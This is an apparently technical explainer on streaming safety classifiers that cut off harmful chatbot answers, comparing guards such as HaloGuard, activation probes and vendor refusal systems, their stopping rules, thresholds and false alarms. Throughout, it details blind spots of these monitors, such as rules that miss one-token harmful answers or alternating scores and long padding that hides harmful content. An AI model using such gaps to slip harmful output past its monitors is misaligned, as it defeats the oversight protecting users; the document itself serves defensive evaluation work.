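A guard can score well on such data without using much of the answer. A harmful prompt is strong evidence that the answer will be harmful, and when the model refuses, its first few words usually show it. Very little in the corpus trained the guard to detect a change later in the answer.

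Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe, so a guard can only tell them apart by their text. It handles a pair correctly if it flags the harmful answer and not the safe one.

The guard got 13.9% of the pairs right. It flagged both answers in 45.8% of them and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful answers, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful content began. The usual benchmark scoring would count those early alarms as successes.

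The guard gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of pairs, and many of its alarms came before the harm. These results suggest that its verdicts depended mostly on the prompt. It made some use of the answers, since in the other 13.9% of pairs it flagged only the harmful one. Lenin and colleagues also see a sign of reliance on the prompt in the fact that the guard never flagged only the safe answer, because they expect a guard that read the answers to get some pairs backwards. That argument is weak, because a guard that read every answer perfectly would never get a pair backwards either.

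The benchmarks provide similar evidence. In an intermediate version of the guard, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer. At the first token, the score was 0.59 on safe answers that the guard went on to flag and 0.24 on those it let through. A single token reveals very little about the answer, so nearly all of that difference must come from the prompt.

The shortcut matters most for harm that appears late. The pesticide question is harmless, so a guard that relies on the prompt starts with a low score and has learned little that would raise it at token 401. If a question sounds dangerous, the same guard may stop a careful, harmless answer in its first sentence.

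FineHarm could encourage the same shortcut, because 12,677 of its 12,837 harmful answers follow a harmful prompt. I calculate from the published totals that labelling each answer by its prompt alone would be right for 78.5% of the dataset. SCM does far better, so it must also use the answers, but its developers did not run a matched-pair test that would show how much it relies on them.

### Training on matched pairs

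To correct the shortcut, Lenin and colleagues built a second corpus of 106,043 answers, about half of them unsafe. They paired every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, similar in vocabulary and length. In a pair about pesticides, both answers might discuss the same toxic ingredient, but only one would explain how to make it. A classifier therefore can't use the prompt or the topic to tell the two apart.

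In this corpus, 51.2% of the unsafe answers begin with safe text, such as a caveat, an overview or a refusal. Lenin and colleagues generated the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately and then joined them, so they know exactly where the harmful part begins and don't need a judge to find the onset. Because many more onsets fall in the middle of answers, they reduced the extra weight near the onset from five to three.

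Two failed attempts show why the pairs need to match closely. In the first, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe answers. This halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe.

In the other attempt, the two answers in each pair came from different language models. The guard's score on matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six standard benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognize each model's writing style. They now generate both answers in a pair with the same model. FineHarm has a similar weakness, because for some prompts the harmless answer came from WildGuard and the harmful one from the uncensored Llama model.

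The 88% is also a reason for caution about the matched-pair test. Lenin and colleagues fixed the test set before generating any of the corrective data, and it shares no prompts with the training set. But the team acknowledges that a guard trained on the corrective pairs has an advantage on the test, because the same process produced both sets. All three authors work at Astroware AI, the company that makes HaloGuard. The result still needs an independent test on naturally occurring answers.

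### Averaging two versions of the guard

Lenin and colleagues trained a copy of the first guard on the corrective corpus alone. They then averaged each parameter in the copy with the same parameter in the original, weighting both equally, and released the resulting model.

They used averaging because the corrective model was better at reading answers but worse as a general classifier. Its scores were closer together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe answers as well as before. Averaging restored the spread of the scores and kept much of the correction. Training a new guard from scratch on both corpora worked less well. In an earlier round of the work, that guard had an average F1 of 70.7, compared with 72.8 for the base guard.

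Averaging also made the guard somewhat worse at catching harm that begins partway through an answer. In an earlier round, Lenin and colleagues compared an equal average with the corrective model alone, using the same decision rule for both. They measured onset recall, which reflects how well a guard catches such harm.

| Model in the earlier round | Onset recall | Average benchmark F1 |
|---|---|---|
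| Equal average of base and corrective models | 47.6% | 81.0 |
| Corrective model alone | 72.6% | 76.3 |

The corrective model gained about five points of onset recall for each point of F1 it lost. This ratio is uncertain, because Lenin and colleagues elsewhere report an F1 of only 69.1 for a corrective model from an earlier round. They also report no matched-pair score for the guard they finally released, so it is unclear how far that guard still relies on the prompt. They suggest that operators who care most about catching harm early may prefer a model weighted towards the corrective side.

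The released guard does much better than the base guard on the standard benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores for both, along with those the Qwen team reports for its 4-billion-parameter streaming guard. HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard, base | HaloGuard, released | Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 91.6 | 96.4 | 84.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 71.7 | 81.7 | 67.6 |
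| BeaverTails | 72.3 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| XSTest | 68.0 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.1 | 83.5 | 83.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 58.9 | 71.9 | 76.4 |
| Average | 72.8 | 83.6 | 81.0 |

The largest gains over the base guard are on XSTest and WildGuardTest, which consist mostly of safe answers to prompts that sound harmful. A guard that judges an answer by its prompt does worst on these, so the gains are consistent with the corrective pairs having weakened this shortcut. Across all six benchmarks, the guard flagged 14.3% of safe answers, down from 23.0%, and missed 19.5% of harmful ones, down from 30.2%.

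HaloGuard's lead over the Qwen guard in overall average depends on HarmBench and SafeRLHF. On the other four benchmarks, the Qwen guard averages 83.5 and HaloGuard 81.0.

HaloGuard's scores are probably also somewhat optimistic. Lenin and colleagues chose its thresholds on the same benchmarks, though the average was still 83.3 when they chose them on one half and tested on the other. A larger concern is that they designed the corrective corpus partly around the base guard's errors on the six benchmarks, so the training targeted the kinds of mistake that these benchmarks reveal, even though it excluded the benchmark answers and near-copies of them.

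Lenin and colleagues also trained a version for 17 languages on about 1.06 million answers from PolyGuardMix, a public dataset that labels only whole answers, so every unsafe answer counts as unsafe from the first token, even if it begins safely. After its own round of corrective training, this version averaged an F1 of 83.1 on a multilingual benchmark, with scores ranging from 88.4 in Spanish to 64.2 in Hindi. The team reports no matched-pair test in any language other than English.

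## From token scores to stopping the answer

The operator needs a decision rule to turn a classifier's scores into one verdict and determine the token at which the answer stops. Scores can jump from one token to the next, so the rule affects both how many harmless answers the system cuts off and how much harmful text it releases before stopping an answer.

Here are nine successive scores, invented for illustration:

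| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Suppose token 3 is the name of a toxic ingredient in a harmless sentence about first aid, and the harmful instructions start at token 6. An ideal rule would let the answer continue past token 3 and stop it at token 6.

### Single scores and counts

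The simplest rule stops the answer at the first score that reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it stops at token 3, which is too early. With a threshold of 0.9, it doesn't stop at token 3, but it also doesn't stop until token 9, the fourth harmful token. No other threshold does better, because the harmless token 3 scores higher than the harmful tokens 6, 7 and 8.

A single threshold has the advantage of working on very short answers. If someone asks whether a dangerous mixture will work and the model answers "Yes", the system may have only one score to act on.

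The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* can use a rule called Delay-k, which stops the answer once k tokens have scored at or above the threshold, whether or not they are consecutive. With k = 3 and a threshold of 0.5, tokens 3, 6 and 7 count, so the answer stops at token 7 rather than at the spike at token 3.

Raising k made the monitor stop fewer answers. Its recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, meaning that it missed about 9% of harmful answers instead of 1%. Its precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98. About 44% of the answers in the dataset are harmful, so these figures imply that the share of harmless answers it stopped fell from roughly 15% to 1.5%. The paper suggests a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer service, where false alarms annoy users.

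Counting high scores suits this monitor because its training labels mark only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. If the scores follow the labels, a rule that requires two high scores in a row will never fire on "pour the acid into the flask", while a rule that requires three high scores, consecutive or not, will fire at "flask".

However, a simple count never resets. Three unrelated high-scoring tokens in different paragraphs have the same effect as three in one sentence, so a long harmless answer has more chances to reach the limit. The rule also can't stop an answer that contains fewer than k high-scoring tokens.

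### Runs and averages

A run rule requires the high scores to be consecutive. The Qwen team's streaming guard acts only when it flags two tokens in a row. With a threshold of 0.70, this rule would stop the example at token 7. It would ignore token 3 because the next token's score drops to 0.12. But it can't act on a one-token answer, and it would never stop an answer whose scores alternated between 0.9 and 0.3.

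A running average of the last three scores smooths out spikes instead of requiring each score to be high. At token 3, the average is only 0.32 despite the spike. It first exceeds 0.75 at token 8, where it reaches 0.78. By then, the model has written three harmful tokens.

Averaging over more tokens makes the score steadier but slower to respond. Cunningham and colleagues averaged their activation probe's logits over 16 tokens during training. Suppose the logit is −3 throughout the safety advice in the pesticide answer and jumps to 3 at token 401, where the harmful passage begins. The 16-token average reaches 0, a probability of 50%, at token 408, when half the window is harmful. It doesn't reach 2, a probability of 88%, until token 414. If the harmful passage lasted only five tokens, the average would stay below zero.

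In use, the probe has an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight:

sₜ = a·zₜ + (1 − a)·sₜ₋₁

Here zₜ is the latest logit, sₜ₋₁ is the previous average, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the average responds. The system stores only one number between tokens, whereas a 16-token window requires a list of recent scores. Cunningham and colleagues chose this version for convenience and did not try it in training because the ordinary average already worked well there.

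### HaloGuard's two-part rule

Lenin and colleagues combine a single threshold with a run. If pₜ is the score at token t, HaloGuard 2.0 stops the answer at the first token where

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70.

The first part is for short answers that comply immediately, where one very confident score may be the only evidence. The second is for answers that become harmful gradually and produce a series of moderately high scores. In the example, the second part stops the answer at token 7. If tokens 6 to 8 had scored lower, the first part would still have stopped it at token 9.

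Lenin and colleagues considered only rules for the English guard that could stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. They note that rules based on long runs or averages do well on benchmarks where most harmful answers are long. These rules can miss every very short harmful answer while barely changing the overall F1 score, because the benchmarks contain so few of them.

Their multilingual guard does not meet this requirement. It stops an answer after three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can never flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens. The English rule would also let through a one-token answer with a score of 0.95, or a longer answer with scores alternating between 0.9 and 0.3. A rule that required three high scores, consecutive or not, would stop the longer answer at its fifth token.

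The table shows where each rule stops the example.

| Rule | Stops at token | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 0.8 | 3 | Stops on isolated spikes |
| Three scores above 0.5, anywhere | 7 | Spikes accumulate over a long answer |
| Two consecutive scores of at least 0.70 | 7 | Can't stop a one-token answer |
| HaloGuard's English rule | 7 | Misses isolated scores below 0.975 |
| HaloGuard's multilingual rule | 8 | Can't stop an answer shorter than three tokens |
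| Three-token average above 0.75 | 8 | Slow to react, and misses brief harm |

The example favours rules that wait for a second or third high score, because its only early spike is harmless. If token 3 had contained the one dangerous fact in the answer, the single threshold would have been the only rule to stop the answer in time.

### Why one stop is final

HaloGuard latches its verdict, so later, lower scores cannot reverse it. Without a latch, a system might hide only the tokens that score at least 0.8. In the example, it would hide tokens 3, 8 and 9. The user would lose a harmless word and still see the first two tokens of the instructions.

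A latch also fits HaloGuard's training labels, which mark every token after the onset as unsafe.

However, a latch makes each mistake more serious, since one false alarm loses the rest of the answer. Cunningham and colleagues took this into account when they trained their probe. They had labels only for whole exchanges, so the harmless opening of an answer that later turned harmful was labelled "harmful". If a harmless answer began with the same words, ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%.

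They therefore weighted each token's error by how harmful the probe considered the text at that point. If z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at token t, its weight is

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ),

where the sum covers all the scored tokens in the exchange. A token with a logit of 2 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a logit of −4. In an exchange with a "harmful" label, the probe can therefore score the harmless opening low at almost no penalty, provided it scores the harmful part high. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm can dominate the loss, much as it would determine the outcome in use.

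This weighting and the 16-token average each reduced the number of attacks that got past the probe, and the two together worked best.

### Setting thresholds on whole conversations

Because one flag stops an answer, the false-alarm rate per token is a poor guide to how many harmless answers will be cut off. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one token in 10,000, and harmless answers are 600 tokens long. The system cuts off 6% of harmless answers if each wrong flag falls in a different answer, but far fewer if the flags cluster in a few answers.

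Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds by the share of conversations the classifier would stop, usually aiming for 0.1% of WildChat conversations. One way to meet that target is to run the classifier over 10,000 conversations, record the highest smoothed score in each, and choose a threshold that exactly 10 of those scores exceed.

This method makes classifiers with different score scales comparable. A score of 0.9 may be rare for one classifier and common for another, but a setting that stops one conversation in a thousand means the same in practice for both. The target counts all stops, including any justified ones, so the false-alarm rate on the sample cannot exceed 0.1%.

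A classifier set to stop a given share of one sample can stop a considerably different share of other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set both their older pair of input and output classifiers and their exchange classifier to stop 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the pair refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier 0.038%, about half as many. Some of that difference may come from the traffic, because the two systems guarded different Claude models in the paper's tests. An operator needs to check the threshold on its own users' conversations, especially in fields such as chemistry, where an everyday sample contains few examples.

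Lenin and colleagues instead chose HaloGuard's thresholds by searching, in steps of 0.025, for the best combination on their six benchmarks, and used a single rule for all six. Choosing thresholds separately for each benchmark would have raised the average F1 score by about three points, but conversations in real use don't come labeled with the benchmark they resemble.

Nearly half the answers in those benchmarks are harmful, but almost all ordinary traffic is harmless. A threshold that balances misses and false alarms on the benchmarks could therefore produce far more false alarms than correct stops in an ordinary chatbot. Lenin and colleagues advise operators to set each model's threshold according to its own errors. Their English guard misses harmful answers more often than it flags harmless ones, while the multilingual guard does the reverse.

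### What the system can do after a stop

In HaloGuard, the guard supplies only the signal, and the application determines what happens next. The simplest option is to cut the answer off. This prevents further harm from the answer but leaves the user with an unfinished sentence and any harmful text already shown.

An application can also remove the partial answer from the screen. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, recommends treating text from an interrupted answer as incomplete and discarding it. Removing the text keeps the user from mistaking it for a finished answer, but the user may already have read or copied it.

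Holding back a short buffer prevents some of the leak. If harm begins at token o, the system stops at token s, and the buffer contains B tokens, then

leak = max(0, s − o + 1 − B).

In the pesticide answer, a 10-token buffer would halve the 20-token leak and delay the text by a fifth of a second. A buffer also makes slower rules more practical. In the nine-token example, a two-token buffer would prevent any leak with HaloGuard's English rule, and a three-token buffer would do the same with the three-token average.

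The application can replace the interrupted answer with a refusal. *From Judgment to Interference* also mentions generating the answer again or switching to another model, which are both possible because the monitor is separate from the model it guards. A new answer might be harmless, since models usually choose tokens with some randomness. But Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal.

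Passing the request to a less capable model can limit the harm while still giving the user an answer. It also makes a false alarm less serious, because a chemistry student may get a somewhat worse answer instead of none. Anthropic decides separately for each model and type of harm whether a flagged request may go to a weaker model or must end in a refusal.

For less urgent cases, the application can let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. A false alarm then takes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user, so the operator can set a lower threshold for review than for stopping. Reviewing the answer afterward is a poor choice for severe harms, because the user already has all of it by then.

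### What developers receive from Anthropic

When a classifier refuses a request, either before the answer starts or partway through, Anthropic returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so a developer who monitors only error messages will miss it. Anthropic also marks refused requests in a batch as "succeeded". In its service for managed agents, a refusal ends the turn and leaves the session idle.

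The response normally names one of five categories, though the category can be empty. The category determines whether Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any text.

| Category | What the classifier is looking for | Charge if refused before any text |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware, exploits or other cyber harm | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
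| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic says it charges for these early refusals to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges only in categories where it measured few false alarms as of September 2026. In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, refusals before any text were free in every category and did not count towards a developer's usage limits. They now count towards those limits even when they are free.

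If the classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already sent, whatever the category. For example, if the pesticide answer follows 5,000 tokens of conversation and stops after the user has received 420 tokens, the developer pays for all 5,420. The developer pays even if the classifier stopped the answer by mistake, and even though Anthropic recommends discarding the partial answer.

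Developers can have Anthropic automatically retry a refused request on another Claude model. They can accept the model Anthropic recommends for the category or choose up to three models themselves. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the retry. If the substitute model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal.

When the developer is streaming the answer, the substitute continues from the partial text in the same stream, and a marker shows where it took over. This works well after a false alarm, because the user gets a complete answer with little interruption. But after a correct stop, any harmful text that leaked remains in the answer, and the substitute reads it before continuing. When the developer isn't streaming, Anthropic leaves out the partial text and the substitute starts again from the original request.

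AWS offers a similar choice to developers who use Claude through Amazon and handle retries themselves. They can resend the original request for a new answer, or add the partial text so that the substitute continues it. To apply the credit from Anthropic's refusal to the retry, they must retry within five minutes and leave the original messages unchanged.

Automatic retries can also prevent some of the repeated refusals caused by leaving a refused turn in the conversation. After a conversation moves to a substitute model, Anthropic keeps a record of the switch for about an hour and usually sends later turns directly to the substitute.

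Trying another model doesn't help with the reasoning_extraction category, for which Anthropic recommends no substitute. The cause may be an instruction in the developer's own software, such as a form with a field for the model's reasoning. Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt in these cases.

### Microsoft's settings for filtering and flagging

Microsoft gives developers more control over the threshold. Its Azure filter sorts content by severity, and according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, customers can set the level to block for each category, separately for prompts and answers. A developer could therefore let users describe violence in a prompt but apply a stricter limit to the model's answer. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off altogether.

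By default, the service buffers streamed text and releases it in chunks. A developer who chooses the faster mode, the asynchronous filter, has to handle a stop that may come after the user has seen the offending words.

Microsoft lets developers choose between annotation and filtering for some checks, including one that looks for claims the source material doesn't support. In annotation mode, Microsoft reports where the unsupported passage begins and ends but leaves the answer intact, while in filter mode it blocks the content.

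## Why later parts of a long answer can trip the classifier

A circuit-breaker classifier may let several pages of an answer through and then stop it in the middle of a sentence. The harm may have begun in that sentence, or the new details may look harmful only when combined with earlier ones. The classifier may also have made a chance mistake, since the more text it scores, the more likely it is to make at least one. Or the answer may be longer than the examples the classifier was trained on. Operators need to know which of these happened, because fixing one problem can make another worse.

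### Harm that begins late

The harmful passage in the pesticide answer starts at token 401, so a classifier that judges only the text so far should not stop the answer before then. A stop at token 420 comes late in the answer but only 19 tokens after the harmful passage starts.

Such answers are rare in the first corpus that Lenin and colleagues built. But most of the harmful answers in that corpus came from models that comply at once, so it may not reflect how often answers turn harmful partway through in ordinary use.

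A late alarm can also be a slow response to harm that began early. *SentGuard* reports the sentence in which several guards first flag the same harmful answers. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, the average was sentence 2.6 for the paper's own guard, 8.2 for GPT-5.5 acting as a guard, and 13.2 for the Qwen team's 8-billion-parameter streaming guard. These differences come from the guards, since the answers were the same. When the slowest guard stops an answer in its thirteenth sentence, the user may already have read ten sentences of harmful text.

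### Details that add up

Suppose the owner of a holiday home asks how burglars work. Over a long answer, the model describes which windows people forget to lock, how long alarm companies take to respond, which signs show that a house is empty, and when neighbours are least likely to notice. Each detail could come from a crime-prevention leaflet, but together they begin to look like a plan for a burglary.

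The classifier scores each new sentence together with everything before it, so a detail late in the answer can get a higher score than it would alone. Suppose the logit starts at −4 (a probability of 2%) and each detail raises it by 1. The fifth detail brings it to 1, or 73%, which passes a threshold of 70%. If the same detail had come first, the logit would have been −3, or about 5%. Real classifiers don't add up details this neatly, but the detail that triggers the stop doesn't have to be any worse than the others.

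An exchange classifier also takes earlier turns into account. If the user asked an hour before when a particular neighbour would be away, a routine paragraph about window locks might lead the classifier to stop the answer.

Such an alarm can be correct. A classifier that couldn't combine details would miss harm spread over several paragraphs, and whether five facts that could each appear in a leaflet amount to a burglary guide depends on the operator's policy. How often accumulated details cause false alarms is less clear. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused a smaller share of production traffic than the older pair of classifiers, so reading more context doesn't necessarily lead to more refusals. But they don't break those refusals down by conversation length or position in the answer.

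### More text gives more chances for a false alarm

A latched verdict depends on the highest score so far, which can rise or stay level but never fall. For example, if five successive scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the highest so far after each one is 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. If the operator uses a moving average, its highest value so far also never falls. Sharma and colleagues used the highest score so far as the classifier's prediction for each prefix during training, and found that this improved performance.

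Each further stretch of harmless text therefore gives the classifier another chance to raise a false alarm. If a stretch of 100 tokens causes one with probability q, and the stretches are independent, the probability for an answer of n stretches is

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q = 0.01%, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.05% for an answer of 5 stretches (500 tokens) and about 1% for an answer of 100 stretches (10,000 tokens).

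In this calculation, every stretch carries the same 0.01% risk of a false alarm, no matter how late it comes. Most false alarms in the long answer still come after token 500, because 95 of its 100 stretches are there.

In practice, the scores of neighbouring stretches are correlated because they share a prompt, a subject and a style. A classifier that accepts the first page about pesticides will probably accept the second. If all the stretches passed or failed together, the risk would stay at 0.01% however long the answer grew. For 100 stretches, the true risk can be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, so the calculation shows that risk rises with length, but not by how much.

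*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for the effect. It compared taking a single verdict at the end of an answer with flagging the answer if any token's score crosses the threshold. For Kelp, one of the streaming guards tested, the second method flagged more safe answers in all six combinations of model and test set. The smallest increase was from 9.2% to 10.9%. On Qwen3-8B's answers to WildGuard prompts, the rate nearly tripled, from 2.6% to 7.5%. The team used its own reconstruction of Kelp, and some of its results differ from those in the original Kelp paper.

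*SentGuard* reports a more extreme example. It counts a safe answer as wrongly stopped if a guard flags it at any sentence. WildGuard, a classifier built for finished answers, wrongly stopped 45% of the safe answers in the paper's own test set. Yet its F1 score on the finished answers was 95.4. If the set contains equal numbers of safe and harmful answers, that score means it wrongly flagged at most about 10% of the safe ones.

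However, many of these alarms may have come early, because the test answers include the model's written reasoning, where the model can discuss a dangerous request before deciding to decline it. The result shows how much damage a latched verdict can do when a classifier misjudges unfinished text, but it doesn't show that the misjudgments come late in the answer.

A score that can only rise doesn't have to produce more false alarms if training takes the rise into account. The detector in *TRACE* assigns each token a small risk, qᵢ, and combines the risks with the same formula as above:

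Rₜ = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ).

During training, the team compares the running total at the end of each answer with the label for the whole answer, so the detector has to keep the total low throughout a safe answer. Its false-alarm rates were about the same with the running total as with a single classification at the end.

This only teaches the detector to handle lengths that occur in training. If it gives every harmless token a risk of 0.0003, the total is 46% after 2,048 tokens, the most that Garg and colleagues used from any answer. That is just below their threshold of 50%. The total would pass the threshold at token 2,311, even though the risk per token hadn't increased.

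Garg and colleagues also sorted safe answers by length into five equal groups. On S-Eval, a set of safety-test prompts, most false alarms from both detectors fell in the longest group. The pattern on WildGuard was less regular. Unfamiliar length probably doesn't explain the false alarms on long answers, because the team cut both training and test answers at 2,048 tokens.

Long answers may have given the detectors more chances to make a mistake, but their content may also differ from that of short ones. Many safe answers to risky prompts are refusals, which are usually short and easy to recognize. The team reran the prompts for another experiment. Among prompts that had originally received safe answers, refusals made up 50% to 85% of the new replies on S-Eval, compared with 23% to 31% on WildGuard. The longest safe answers on S-Eval may therefore be the ones that discuss a dangerous subject.

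Operators can partly separate these explanations by measuring false alarms per 100 tokens among answers that are still running. If chance alone is responsible, the rate should stay level or fall, because the answers most likely to trigger an alarm are stopped early. If the rate rises, later text is getting higher scores. The cause could be accumulated details, unfamiliar length, or longer answers being about riskier subjects.

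### Answers longer than the classifier's training examples

Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard with a 2,048-token limit on the policy, prompt and answer combined. If the policy and prompt take 512 tokens, as they did in the team's speed tests, 1,536 remain for the answer. When the limit cut off the harmful passage in an unsafe answer, the team left that answer out of the loss, so their English guard was never trained on harm that began beyond the limit.

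Anthropic has tested longer texts, but its published figures provide little evidence about the effect of length. Cunningham and colleagues cut off the conversations in their fixed collection of attacks at 20,000 tokens before testing their activation probe. Their month of production traffic may have included longer conversations, but they report only overall rates. Sharma and colleagues generated long attacks to train their classifiers, which should help with long texts, but they don't give error rates by length either.

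A classifier may still work well on texts longer than those in its training data. But the operator can't assume that its threshold will produce the same number of false alarms on them, because longer texts may change the scores as well as produce more of them.

The most detailed evidence on very long texts comes from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts for most of the probes. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, made by adding related open-source code to short requests. The harmless requests came from the same collection as the short harmless test prompts, so much of the difference between the short-prompt and long-prompt results should come from the added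 code.

The results depended heavily on how each probe combined its token scores. An attention probe, for example, learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average. The table shows six of the probes and an ordinary Gemini model prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
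| Highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.7% |
| Highest token scores, 20 sets of weights | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.3% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Taking the highest score made one probe flag 82% of harmless long prompts, so it was almost useless on them. Averaging the scores over the whole prompt avoided these false alarms but missed nearly every attack, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average of 900,000 scores. In the paper's results, the ordinary attention probe also missed most long attacks, which contradicts the paper's description of it as flagging too much on long prompts.

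The moving-average probe also shows why the independence calculation is a poor guide to how much the false-alarm rate rises with length. The short attack prompts were under 10,000 tokens. If the short harmless ones were too, the long prompts were on average at least 90 times as long. With 90 independent chances at 1.01% each, the false-alarm rate would be about 60%, but Kramár and colleagues measured 13.55%, which is about what 14 independent chances would produce.

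*LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guards on texts padded with harmless material, from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. These guards give a single verdict on the whole text, so a running maximum doesn't affect them. They mainly failed by missing harmful texts. As the texts got longer, the share of harmful texts that WildGuard caught fell from 86% to 0.1%, while the share caught by OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-Safeguard fell from 84% to 69%. The paper attributes this partly to the harmful material becoming a smaller share of the text and partly to length itself.

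In *LongGuard*, WildGuard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and two of Nvidia's Nemotron guards also seemed to raise more false alarms on longer texts. Invalid verdicts, where a guard gives no usable answer, could explain the whole increase if the paper counts them as errors. WildGuard, for example, correctly passed 84% of safe texts at the shortest length and 57% at the longest, but about 40% of its verdicts at the longest length appear to have been invalid. A third Nemotron guard passed a larger share of safe texts as length increased, up from 89% to 99%.

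Few published measurements show how false alarms change as a model's own answer grows. *TRACE* groups answers by length but stops at 2,048 tokens. The Gemini tests cover much longer text, but the length comes from the prompts. Added code or filler may also affect a classifier differently from an answer that stays on one subject. There is good reason to expect length to matter in a 10,000-token answer, but these studies don't show by how much.

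### Why the last words on screen may not be the cause

Text before the last sentence can cause an answer to stop. The last sentence may have completed a pattern that began much earlier, as in the burglary example, or it may have come after the text that raised the score. A rule that waits for several high scores lets a few more tokens through, and a filter that runs in the background can let through a whole paragraph.

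A buffer has the opposite effect. If it holds back all the harmful text in the pesticide answer, the user sees only safety advice and could reasonably conclude that the advice about gloves triggered the stop.

A classifier that makes forecasts, like the guard in *Predict, Don't React*, can stop an answer before any harmful text appears. It can stop at a harmless sentence because similar sentences often led to harmful ones.

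Running the request again may produce a complete answer. If the pesticide question leads to a synthesis route in one run out of twenty, a second run after a correct stop would usually finish without any harmful content. A second run after a false alarm might also finish, because the model may choose different words. Starting a new conversation changes the result further by removing the earlier turns that an exchange classifier would read.

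A completed rerun is therefore weak evidence that the first stop was a mistake. The second answer could even be harmful, with the classifier having missed it.

### Telling a true late alarm from a false one

The operator needs the complete text up to the stop, including any tokens the user never saw. A reviewer can look for the earliest passage that breaks the policy, taking the whole conversation into account. If the alarm came after such a passage, the stop was correct, though possibly slow. If no passage breaks the policy, the text was harmless when the system stopped it. For a classifier that makes forecasts, the operator can also have the model continue from the stopping point several times to see how often harm follows.

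Scoring altered versions of the text can help the operator find out why a later part of an answer tripped the classifier. If the classifier is an activation probe, the operator also has to run the guarded model on each version to get new activations.

| Text to score again | If the score is now low | If the score is still high |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and final passage, with the rest of the answer removed | Earlier text or total length mattered | The final passage and prompt are enough |
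| The same, with harmless filler in place of the missing text | The earlier details probably mattered | Length probably mattered, if the first score was low |
| Full text, with the final passage reworded | Particular words probably caused a spike | The score probably depends on the meaning |

These tests can mislead because removing earlier text may also remove a warning that made the final passage harmless, or the definition of a code word that made it harmful. Filler can also weaken the signal, as the results in *LongGuard* suggest. Several altered versions that give the same result are therefore stronger evidence than one.

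An operator can check a guard more generally by running a matched-pair test with long answers, like the one the first version of HaloGuard usually failed. If the guard stops both answers in a pair, something other than the harm probably triggered it.

The proportion of late alarms that are correct also depends on how often answers turn harmful late. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 long answers, of which 10 turn harmful, and the classifier catches all 10. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it also stops about 50 harmless answers, so about one alarm in six is correct. At 1%, it stops about 1,000 harmless answers, and about one alarm in a hundred is correct. If answers also become more likely to turn harmful as they grow longer, a higher proportion of late alarms will be correct than in this example.

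### Ways to reduce late false alarms

Smoothing the scores over a few tokens leaves much of the problem unsolved. In the Gemini tests, the moving average gave half the weight to the latest token and a quarter to the one before, and the probe still flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts.

Averaging over the whole answer can hide harm that appears late. Suppose the pesticide answer has a logit of −3 on each of its 400 harmless tokens and then 3 on each of the 200 harmful ones. The average never rises above −1, or 27%, so a threshold of 50% would let the answer through. The 10-token window that Kramár and colleagues chose for further testing was a better compromise, with 1.23% false alarms and 3.0% of attacks missed on long prompts.

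An operator can also check less often. The answers in *SentGuard*'s speed tests averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so checking once per chunk gives 16 chances for a false alarm instead of 160. False alarms probably fall by much less than a factor of ten, because neighbouring tokens get similar scores. But the operator then has to either hold back each chunk until it has been checked or accept a longer leak of harmful text.

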